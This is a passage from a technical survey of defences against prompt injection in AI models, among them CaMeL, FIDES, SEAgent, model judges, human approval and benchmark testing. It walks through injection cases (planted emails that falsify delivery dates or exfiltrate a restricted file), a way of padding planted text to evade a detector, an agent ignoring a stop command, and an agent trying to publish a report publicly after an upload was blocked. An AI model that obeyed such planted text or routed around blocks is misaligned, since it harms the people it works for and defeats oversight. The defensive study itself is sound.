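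CaMeL's labels can also miss a leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that it raises a variable's label only on the branch that actually runs. An adaptation of their example to the readiness file would be:

```python
first = True
second = True
if unit_is_ready:
    first = False
if first:
    second = False
if second:
    send_mail(to="supplier", body="Thank you")
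```

If the unit is ready, the program skips the line that would change `second`, so `second` stays true and keeps its public label. The supplier receives a thank-you message only when the unit is ready. An attacker can't write this program through the planted email, so the flaw leaves a gap in the guarantee but isn't easy to exploit. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which labels cover such cases, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that they do. Their theorem applies to every program in the language, including code that a model generates, but it does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

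A more practical problem arises when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A planted entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated that request as its user's instructions and added the email to its program, even though each agent had followed its own plan correctly.

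Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the data keeps its labels when it reaches the next agent. Unlike any token format, this would preserve the record of where the planted email came from when the officer's assistant asks the reporting agent for help.

Another weakness of CaMeL is that it applies a policy only when a call is about to run, so a long task may fail at its last step. To address this, Nikolaou and colleagues added CaMeLoT, which converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to test rules about the whole program before any tool runs. The unit could require, for example, that no path through the program changes a delivery date without first looking up the order. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged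 model tries to repair the program. The check may reject some safe programs because it assumes that a loop can run any number of times. CaMeL must still handle facts that emerge only when the program runs, such as which file a search returns.

### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the prompt's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the prompt keeps its label. The model can pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting the variable puts its contents into the prompt, which then takes on the stricter label.

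FIDES also labels the decision to make a call and each of the call's arguments separately. A policy can therefore require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

Its confidentiality guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an outsider could infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any call with a public effect once the agent had read something secret. They assume that the user, the model's configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

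Some tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted text. An officer might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and FIDES records that limit in the answer's label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the meeting details into a variable for the calendar tool.

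Costa and colleagues count the tasks in AgentDojo where the next step depends on the data: 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but about 43% of banking and messaging tasks. Doing whatever a letter asks is much harder than finding a meeting, because the possible answers don't fit into a short list as they do for a meeting.

### Type-directed privilege separation

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of restricted answers into a complete design. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and may return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. It can return several values at once, but the designer limits how many so that an attacker can't encode a message in a long list. Free text never reaches the privileged agent, which chooses the actions.

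The researchers built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance.
- A calendar agent receives a list of proposed meeting times. The description of the meeting goes into the calendar without passing through the privileged agent.
- A programming agent receives file and line numbers, the type of bug and a few other fixed choices instead of the bug report.

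This guarantees that an attacker can't send the privileged agent a command of their own. The design only works if the designer can find a set of values that describes the task well enough, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one for the programming agent. It also doesn't prevent deception, so a dishonest reviewer can still earn a high score for a bad product, and a false bug report can send the programming agent to the wrong file.

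### Mandatory access control for agents

Mandatory access control applies a central policy to every user and program, and none of them can grant exceptions. SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, adapts this to agents. It records each tool call and message as a link in a graph, then looks for forbidden paths before the next call runs. One rule blocks the email tool if the agent has already used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks a call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered text from outside the system led to it.

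SEAgent can run without changing how the model plans, but it labels tools rather than individual pieces of data. `search_files` would therefore have the same label whether it returned the readiness file or the depot's opening hours. A sensitive label would block every email after a file search, while a general one would let the agent send the readiness file out. The unit could avoid this by providing separate search tools for general and restricted files. The rule about outside text would also block the delivery updates if the unit labelled `read_mail` as an unfiltered outside source.

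The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and a rule covers every dangerous path, because SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. Zero trust denies such calls by default, so SEAgent would need to run behind rules like the unit's three layers. For some calls, a policy can have SEAgent ask the user, who may choose to always allow that pattern, so the policy is less mandatory than the name suggests.

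### Attack success and task completion

The papers that introduced these designs and other studies tested them with different models and benchmarks, so the results below are not a ranking. The CaMeL figures come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who adapted AgentDojo for several cooperating agents and used a separate benchmark of industrial tasks to measure performance on ordinary work.

| Design | Attack success without and with it | Task completion without and with it |
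|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent, average of five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
| Multi-CaMeL, same models | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points lower |
| FIDES, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 152 successful injections → 0 | Office 75% → 59%; travel 70% → 41%; banking 99% → 53%; messaging 93% → 48% |
| Type-directed, shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Type-directed, calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90% → 91% |
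| Type-directed, programming | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo for attacks and API-Bank for ordinary tasks | 39.1% → 0% | One tool 70% → 75%; two tools 79% → 71%; three or more 63% → 68% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because each attack depended on something the design forbids. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a supply unit does not know in advance where attacks will come from.

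An ordinary agent with the same labels and policy checks also suffered no successful injections. Hiding data in variables let FIDES finish more tasks under those checks, with an average completion rate about eight points higher. FIDES completed 48% of the messaging tasks, compared with 20% for the ordinary agent. But the ordinary agent completed 73% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for FIDES, because the policy allowed many of the travel tools to run on untrusted text and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

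The CaMeL figures probably understate how much full protection reduces performance, because Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off all policies on the data in tool calls. Garby and colleagues report that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Their own agent, which always enforces its labels, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

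The loss is smaller with better models. For the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 13.4 points. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence, so on this benchmark CaMeL only made it less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test.

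SEAgent's results are the hardest to interpret because Ji and colleagues measured attacks on one benchmark and ordinary work on another. The results therefore don't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the rules would block. Many of those tasks involve reading outside text and then changing something, which SEAgent forbids.

All of these results come from benchmarks and simulations. Millstone and colleagues come closest to production use, since they based their tool boundary prototype on a system that Redpanda runs in production, but they report no results from that system. Their boundary also doesn't track data from one call to the next. It can guarantee that a field it removed was absent from one exchange, but not that the protected information had no influence on anything else the agent did.

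### Why the false delivery date survives

Labels can still improve the original delivery task. Suppose the assistant first uses `query_parts` to list the open orders and their suppliers. For each order, a quarantined model reads only that supplier's emails and returns a date. The order number then comes from the unit's database and is trusted, while the date carries a label that names the supplier as a possible writer. The unit can add a rule for `update_delivery`:

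W(date) ⊆ {supplier of the order, unit}

If supplier A's email gives a date for one of supplier B's orders, the PDP refuses the change, because A could have written the date.

If A gives a false date for A's own order, the label is correct and the rule allows the call. The label records who could have written the date, and the unit expects A to provide it. Fixing the program in advance doesn't help, since even a correct program has to read a date from this email and enter it. Type restrictions don't help either, because a false date has the same type as a true one. The unit would need independent evidence, such as a carrier's tracking record, to detect the false date.

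The rule also depends on knowing who sent the email. Mail servers can authenticate sender addresses, as Costa and colleagues note, but email from a stolen mailbox would still pass that check.

The false summary gets through for a similar reason. FIDES labels its final answer, so the officer's screen could mark a summary that draws on untrusted text. But nearly every summary of the supplier emails would have that mark, and the officer might soon stop noticing it.

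### What the DoD and NIST leave open

The DoD's data tags could supply many of the confidentiality labels. The readiness file's "restricted" tag, for example, is easy to convert into a list of permitted readers. But the DoD's reference architecture does not specify what tag a model's output should have if it draws on two documents with different tags. It also has little on integrity, so a supplier's email would need an additional label for its origin.

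Missing tags cause more disruption when labels spread from a file to the whole prompt. The safe assumption is that nobody outside the unit may read an untagged file. If a search returns one untagged file along with ten harmless ones, the assistant can no longer email any supplier from that prompt.

The prompt's label is a useful summary of the recent history that NIST's contextual algorithm uses. However, SP 800-207 does not require the history to include what an agent has read, nor does it specify how to combine labels or when a restriction should end.

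The gateway can maintain one label for the whole prompt, but it can't follow individual values inside the runtime as CaMeL and FIDES do. If the gateway accepts finer labels from the runtime, the runtime's interpreter becomes part of the enforcement system, which conflicts with NIST's advice to keep enforcement independent of the application's code. Attestation could prove that the interpreter is an approved version before the gateway relies on its labels.

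### Relaxing a label

Strict labels eventually block something the officer needs, so someone has to be able to relax them. Endorsement does this by marking untrusted data as trusted, and declassification does it by letting more people read restricted data.

Kolluri and colleagues added endorsement to Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them. The model can also prompt the user to endorse a variable's contents before reading them. If an email lists ten tasks, for example, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without human intervention, compared with 50% for FIDES.

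Ten approvals are tedious, but each one lets the officer examine a specific call. An endorsement covers everything in the email, including hidden instructions the officer may never notice, and the trusted-action rule will no longer stop the calls that follow. Endorsing only the values the task needs would be safer. If the quarantined model extracts "order 4471, 18 December", the officer can check those two values and leave the rest of the email untrusted.

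Prudentia leaves out declassification because whether private data should be released often depends on the situation, which the user can judge better from a particular call. Garby and colleagues' language keeps endorsement and declassification separate in another way, by letting a program endorse data without weakening its confidentiality label. If the officer mistakenly endorsed the planted email, the permitted-flow rule would still treat the readiness file as restricted. This protection would work only if the unit required outgoing mail to pass both rules, because Kolluri and colleagues' policy allows a message that passes either one.

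## Behaviour scores, human approval and withdrawal of access

The unit can't settle every call in advance with fixed rules and provenance labels. A nine-month delay to a delivery may be genuine, and the officer may have a good reason to write to a company that isn't in the directory. The PDP can score such a call, have a model assess it or hold it for a person. Since any of these can let a harmful call through, the unit also needs a way to stop a task halfway and repair the damage.

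### How a good identity score hides a warning

Suppose the PDP scores each call on identity, device and behaviour, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and allows it if the total is at least 0.7. The assistant begins writing to addresses it has never used, so its behaviour score drops to 0.1. Its identity and device are still perfect:

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

The PDP allows the call. Even a behaviour score of zero would leave a total of 0.70, which meets the threshold. When every other input is perfect, as is usual in an injection, a signal with weight w can stop a call on its own only if

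w > 1 − threshold

Giving behaviour a larger weight would help, but it is simpler to set a minimum behaviour score and hold any call that falls below it, whatever its other scores.

### What counts as normal for an agent

An accountant's habits change slowly, but the officer's assistant may legitimately update seven orders in the morning and search 200 files for the monthly report in the afternoon. A reworded prompt or a new model version can also change which calls it makes for the same task. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes and replacing its old baseline with a new one before it resumes work. That is reasonable for an agent with dangerous tools, provided the unit finds out about the change.

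Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how fragile learned baselines are. One of their detectors combined counts of each tool with ten session features, such as length and the share of calls that write something. It caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 20 sessions in 1,000 contained a successful hijack, the detector would flag about 15 of them along with 188 harmless sessions, so only one alert in 13 would be real.

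When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names, as if every tool were new, the false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. None of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. An attacker could also influence the score directly. The detector had learned that hijacked sessions tend to have short tool results, and adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of hijacked sessions it caught from 77% to 3%. The study did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

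Some simpler signals are likely to survive a change of model, because they concern what the assistant does to the unit's records and contacts:

| Signal | What would stand out | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | All seven delivery dates change in one morning, when two or three usually do | A port strike |
| New recipients | An email to an address the officer has never written to | A new supplier |
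| Tool order | `send_mail` directly after a search that returned a restricted file | The officer asked for the file to go to headquarters |

Each run should be compared with earlier runs of the same task, since an average over all the officer's work would hide most of these changes. Every signal could have a harmless explanation, so each is a better reason to hold a call than to refuse it. Some attacks leave no such signal. In a case from *AgentSentry* (2026), a planted hotel review was meant to make a travel agent recommend a particular hotel. The agent's tool calls matched the user's request, and the injection affected only the final answer.

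### Agentic-ZTA

A PDP can have language models produce scores instead of calculating them from measurements. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built such a PDP in *Agentic-ZTA* for a simulated coalition battlefield, where drones and command systems request access to each other's data. A policy engine agent passes each request to specialised agents. Each one looks up the five most relevant policies in its own collection, then returns a recommendation, a trust score s and its confidence c.

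The agents for identity, certificates and threats are "core" agents, and a denial from any of them is final. If they all approve, the engine consults supporting agents, including one for data access policy, and computes

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

It allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.70 for less sensitive zones and 0.85 for more sensitive ones.

Under this formula, the other agents can outvote the data access policy agent. In the paper's worked example, four agents approve a drone's request with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, the last from the data access policy agent. If that agent had given a score of zero with the same confidence, T would be 2.35 / 3.30 = 0.71, and the request would still pass in a zone with a threshold of 0.70. The data access policy agent should therefore have a veto too.

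On 160 synthetic requests, half of which the system should have refused, Agentic-ZTA was right 95% of the time. It allowed three of the 80 bad requests and blocked five of the 80 good ones. Ordinary software that applied the same policies as if-then rules made no mistakes and took 0.7 milliseconds per decision. The agents took 46 to 134 seconds per decision on a machine without a graphics processor. At 46 seconds each, 300 tool calls would take almost four hours.

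Roy and colleagues may be right that the agents can handle new threats that nobody has written a rule for, but the test doesn't show it, because its requests differed in fields such as certificate validity and patch status, which rules can check reliably. The results are a good argument against using models for any decision that a rule can make.

The design is also meant to ensure that a compromised agent can block access but cannot grant it alone. However, all the agents run on the same Llama 3.1 model and receive details of the request in their prompts, so text that leads one agent to approve a request may lead the others to approve it too. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection and say it remains an open question.

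### What to withhold from a model judge

The planted email can fool a model judge that reads it, and the hijacked assistant can also claim that the officer has already approved the message.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge for a programming agent that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. If a file tells the agent to post a password to a website, the judge doesn't receive the file's contents, but it can still refuse the call because the user never asked for it. The judge performed worse when Anthropic included the explanations and results. When the judge received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

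The judge has to see a tool call's arguments to assess them, even though an attacker can influence some of that text, such as an email that the model writes. Without tool results, the judge also can't tell whether a delivery date came from the supplier or the model invented it. In one test in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a judge had to decide whether a model had wrongly granted access, which depended on whether the user had entered the right code. Showing the judge the attacker's input made its yes-or-no decisions much more accurate, but it also shifted the judge's scores and made them slightly worse at ranking the cases.

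Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent did more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the history of a shared project.

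### Comparing a call with the user's request

Some detectors search incoming text for signs of injection without considering the user's request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which claimed an authorization the user had not given. Their AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Detecting the false claim requires comparing it with what the user delegated, which these detectors don't do.

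AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that Abbasi and colleagues also tested, gives a model the user's request and the actions so far, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. Without training on the AgentDojo benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.930. It flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones, so if 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one alert in ten would be real. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the share of real alerts rose to about one in three, but on the other benchmark it was only about one in 19.

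An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested judges that can block a call before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average attack success rate against these models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test could show little about the judge. The effect of a judge is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where a similar review step in OpenAI's Codex reduced attack success from 19.0% to 5.8%.

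A judge like this would be a useful extra check on calls that the three layers of rules allow the officer's assistant to make. It should be able to refuse a call or refer it to the officer, but never to permit one that a rule forbids.

### What the officer should see and approve

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever is in the script. For an outgoing email, the officer should see every recipient's full address, whether each is in the directory, the complete text and a list of the restricted or outside material in the assistant's prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests showing whether an action can be reversed. The gateway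 should build the approval screen from the call itself, because the hijacked model would write a reassuring summary.

The approval also has to apply to that call and no other. Stevens binds each approval to the employee, task, customer ticket and exact arguments with a single hash. For the officer, this could work as follows:

1. The PEP holds the call and computes a hash of the officer's identity, the task, the tool and every argument.
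2. The officer reads the arguments on a screen outside the agent, signs in again and approves that hash.
3. Just before the call runs, the PEP computes the hash again. If a recipient or a word of the message has changed, the hashes differ and the approval is void.
4. The PEP marks the approval as used, so the assistant cannot send the message twice.

The fresh sign-in makes it harder for someone at an unlocked computer to approve a call, but it doesn't make the officer read the message.

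### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more worrying study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

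Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better but still unreliable judgement among 113 people outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions to be made at each prompt, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that those rules referred to them. The groups didn't see the same set of prompts, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

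Layer 2's protection against mail to unknown addresses is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the officer to read each message and reject any bad ones.

The number of prompts depends on the number of calls N, the share r that the rules refer to a person, and the time t that each approval takes:

daily load = N × r × t

Participants who approved every action in Yan's study spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. Checking a real email against a supplier's request could easily take a minute. For an officer whose assistant makes 300 calls a day:

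| Share referred | Approvals a day | At 8 seconds each | At 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| 10% | 30 | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2% | 6 | 48 seconds | 6 minutes |

Nobody will spend five hours a day reviewing calls, so if every call is referred, people will approve them unread or turn the prompts off. Of the 290 incident reports, 80 involved users who had set their agents to run without asking. Referring about two per cent of calls to the officer seems right. An attacker may still try to increase the number of referrals. Zhu and Wang list flooding reviewers with plausible requests as a threat and respond to it with rate limits.

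Asking the user to approve a whole plan also reduces prompts, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that do this. People seem to read plans more carefully, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. However, the officer would approve the plan before the assistant had read the planted email. Plan approval is therefore a good way to set the task scope, but it can't replace approval of a risky call.

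*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying deny rules first, then allow rules, and asking a person to review only the actions that neither set covers. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The unit should do this sorting itself rather than leave it to the model. When Zhu and Wang had models choose how much review each request needed, GPT-OSS-120B chose immediate execution for 86% of the high-risk requests.

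### Stopping a task halfway

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A stop command therefore has to go to the gateway, since a message to the model is only more text in its prompt. For the officer's assistant, stopping a task would involve these steps:

1. The gateway refuses every further call from the task.
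2. The authorization server revokes the assistant's tokens and issues no new ones, including to other agents working on the same task.
3. The gateway cancels calls that are waiting for approval and jobs that the assistant has scheduled.
4. An administrator stops the runtime and keeps its prompt and logs as evidence.

Revoking the token isn't enough on its own, because a tool server that verifies its signature without contacting the authorization server may accept it until it expires. At one call every five seconds, the five-minute token in the earlier example could allow up to 60 more calls. Agentic-ZTA re-evaluates an open session every ten minutes, which could allow up to 120. A gateway that checks each call can refuse the first one made after access is withdrawn.

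The gateway also needs a rule for when to stop a task without waiting for the officer. An agent whose call fails may look for another route. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Those limits suit a confused agent, but stealing the readiness file takes only two calls, so an attempt to send restricted data outside the unit should suspend the task at the first denial. The approval screen could also have separate buttons for refusing a call and stopping the task, because the officer may object to the task itself and not just to one way of doing it.

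Suppose the gateway stops the task after the assistant has changed four of the seven delivery dates. If the gateway recorded the old values, ordinary software can restore them, but it should first check that nobody has corrected an order since. A call that was running when the task stopped may have taken effect, so someone has to check the database. The unit could avoid most of this by saving all seven changes as drafts and applying them together at the end. Nobody can recall an email once it has left the unit, which is a good reason to hold email to outsiders for approval.

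### Planted text that stays behind

Stopping the task doesn't remove the planted email from the assistant's prompt or from any notes it has saved for later. If the officer restarts the assistant with a new token and the old memory, the attack may continue with valid credentials.

The safest response is to start with an empty prompt and quarantine everything the assistant wrote to memory after it read the email. This is easy if each saved note carries a provenance label and the name of its task. Without labels, the unit would have to discard all the notes since the email arrived, including useful ones. AgentSentry tries to save more of the work. It replays the agent's steps to find where outside text changed its behaviour, cleans the context and lets the task continue. For delivery dates, a fresh start takes less effort and is easier to trust.

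Other agents may also have received the text. When a Claude Code helper agent finishes, auto mode reviews everything the helper did and, if it finds a problem, adds a warning to the results before passing them on. The supply unit would do better to discard flagged results, because a warning only works if the next model heeds it.

Before the assistant gets its access back, the unit can test whether the remaining memory still affects its tool calls. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the arguments of tool calls across repeated runs and checks whether each security-critical argument has changed from the baseline. The unit could run the delivery task on dummy orders, with and without the saved notes, and compare the recipients, order numbers and dates.

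## Testing whether the controls limit injection

Before the assistant goes into service, an official must decide whether to authorize it to operate. The unit can show this official its rules, but it cannot yet show that the gateway applies them or that the officer can still get work done.

The official needs results from two tests. An enforcement test assumes that an attacker fully controls the model and checks whether each PEP still refuses forbidden calls. A whole-system test plants instructions in realistic emails and files and measures what the assistant does. The unit needs the enforcement test because the model may ignore the planted text in the whole-system test, and the unit may then wrongly credit the PEP with stopping the attack. It needs the whole-system test to learn how often the rules obstruct legitimate work.

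When evaluating their tool boundary, Millstone and colleagues similarly distinguish what they proved in their mathematical model, what they established about the code through conformance tests, what they observed in the benchmark, and what they know only from designing the production system. An assessor could sort a vendor's claims in the same way.

### The enforcement test

For this test, a short script replaces the language model and sends tool calls with the officer's valid token. The tester works on a copy of the system with dummy records. The expected answers come from the unit's written policy, because answers taken from the PEP's configuration would repeat any mistake in it.

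| Call | Expected result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_record`, although the tool list omits it | Refuse | The PEP hides tools but doesn't check calls |
| `update_delivery` for another unit's order | Refuse | The PEP checks the tool but not the order |
| `update_delivery` with a date one day past the limit | Refuse | The limit is missing or wrong |
| `send_mail` to a colleague and an outsider, in a task that allows email | Hold | The PEP checks only one recipient |
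| An approved email with one word changed | Refuse | The approval isn't tied to the exact message |
| A valid call with an expired token | Refuse | The tool server doesn't check the time |
| `update_delivery` for an open order with a plausible date | Allow | The rules are too strict |

The tester should also check the log for the reason for each refusal. If the token has expired, the PEP will refuse `delete_record` whether or not a rule covers it, so the refusal doesn't show that the rule works. Zhu and Wang use a separate error code for calls outside the user's request, which makes this easy to check.

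After each call, the tester compares the database with its earlier state. Zhu and Wang warn that a tool's real effect may differ from its declared one. For example, a call that should save a draft may change the live record. They also list attacks that reuse an authorization with another user or after the policy has changed, and the script can try both.

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same call, policy and data, so each call needs only one run, and small permitted sets can be tested completely. At 3 milliseconds per decision, a PDP could evaluate all 2,555 calls that the delivery task permits in about eight seconds. There are too many forbidden calls to test them all, so the script should concentrate on those at the edges of each rule.

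As Uppala points out for the tool proxy, the results don't depend on which model is connected, because the model isn't involved in the decision. This isn't true of decisions that rely on a model judge or a person. The script can confirm that the PEP holds an email for the officer, but it can't confirm whether the officer will read it.

The tester then tries to bypass the PEP. From the runtime's machine, the script should try to connect directly to the database, contact each tool server without going through the gateway, and use every credential it can find there. It should also test any streamed responses and any MCP resource, prompt or sampling requests that the unit uses, since the evaluation by Millstone and colleagues left these out.

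A perfect score would mean that the PEP enforces the policy as written, but the PEP would still allow a false date for an open order.

### AgentDojo and the whole-system test

Many whole-system tests follow the pattern of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used for several results in earlier sections. It has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and a stored state, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, which the agent's calls can change.

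A user task is an honest request, such as paying a bill from a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The first version of the benchmark had 629 cases in all. In each case, the software puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write and the agent is likely to read, such as the body of an email.

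Ordinary code then inspects the state of the environment to determine whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
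- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

An attack success rate can be low because the model follows the injection but fails at the attacker's task. This is probably why more capable models were often easier to attack in 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful check, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of security.

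One of AgentDojo's original defences resembles a task scope. Before reading any outside text, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's task, and the software withheld the rest. This lowered attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5%, partly because many user tasks only read data, while the attacks had to change or send something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so limiting the tools could not prevent it. The delivery updates are like those cases. An assessor who sees a good AgentDojo result for a task scope should ask how many of the unit's own tasks only read data.

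Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack that their benchmark did not yet cover. If a user gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, planted text can tell the agent to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs. The planted email could remain in the prompt harmlessly during the delivery updates, then take effect when the officer next asks the assistant to send a file. A test of the officer's assistant should include sessions with several tasks in a row.

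### What happens when the attacker adapts

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo as a framework for new attacks, and warned that a defence can easily stop any specific attack without being robust. Many later evaluations nevertheless reused a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how reliable such results are.

The researchers attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model. The defences were of four kinds: prompts that emphasise the real task, training on known attacks, separate detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack method they expected to work. Most methods were automated loops that tried a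 text, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the rate was above 90% for most of them when attackers adapted to the defence. Two prompting defences let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's stock attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The most resistant detector failed 71% of the time. On a subset of scenarios used to compare attack methods, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

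These attackers had advantages that the person who planted the email may lack. They had large computing budgets, and when attacking detectors, they saw the confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails a supply unit usually gets no such feedback, but if the unit uses a commercial model and a published detector, the stranger can practise on the same products elsewhere and send only the version that works.

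Nasr and colleagues did not test enforcement outside the model. The detectors they tested are separate programs, and one of the hidden checks, MELON, compares the tool calls from two runs, but all of these are designed to detect injections. None checks a call against fixed rules about what the user or the task permits. The paper cites CaMeL, but the researchers did not test it. The study is strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors alone, but it provides no direct evidence about how well a PEP would work.

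An attacker can also adapt to a PEP, but only by finding a harmful call that the rules allow, since persuasive wording has no effect on a fixed rule. The available tests of this are much smaller. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who varied the arguments sometimes got past even the hardened checks. The trials by Millstone and colleagues included 20 tasks in which the attacker adapted to the agent's responses.

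A fixed test set is still useful for catching regressions, such as an update that lets last year's attacks work again. But if those attacks all fail, the assessor has learned very little about next year's. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and that the most it can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Benchmarks and injection rates in late 2026

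AgentDojo's stock attacks are now too weak to test the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on simple tool-calling agents stopped working on new frontier models in mid-2025. For example, GPT-5.5 with no defence in place resisted every attack in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. AgentDojo is still useful for comparing how much different controls interfere with legitimate tasks.

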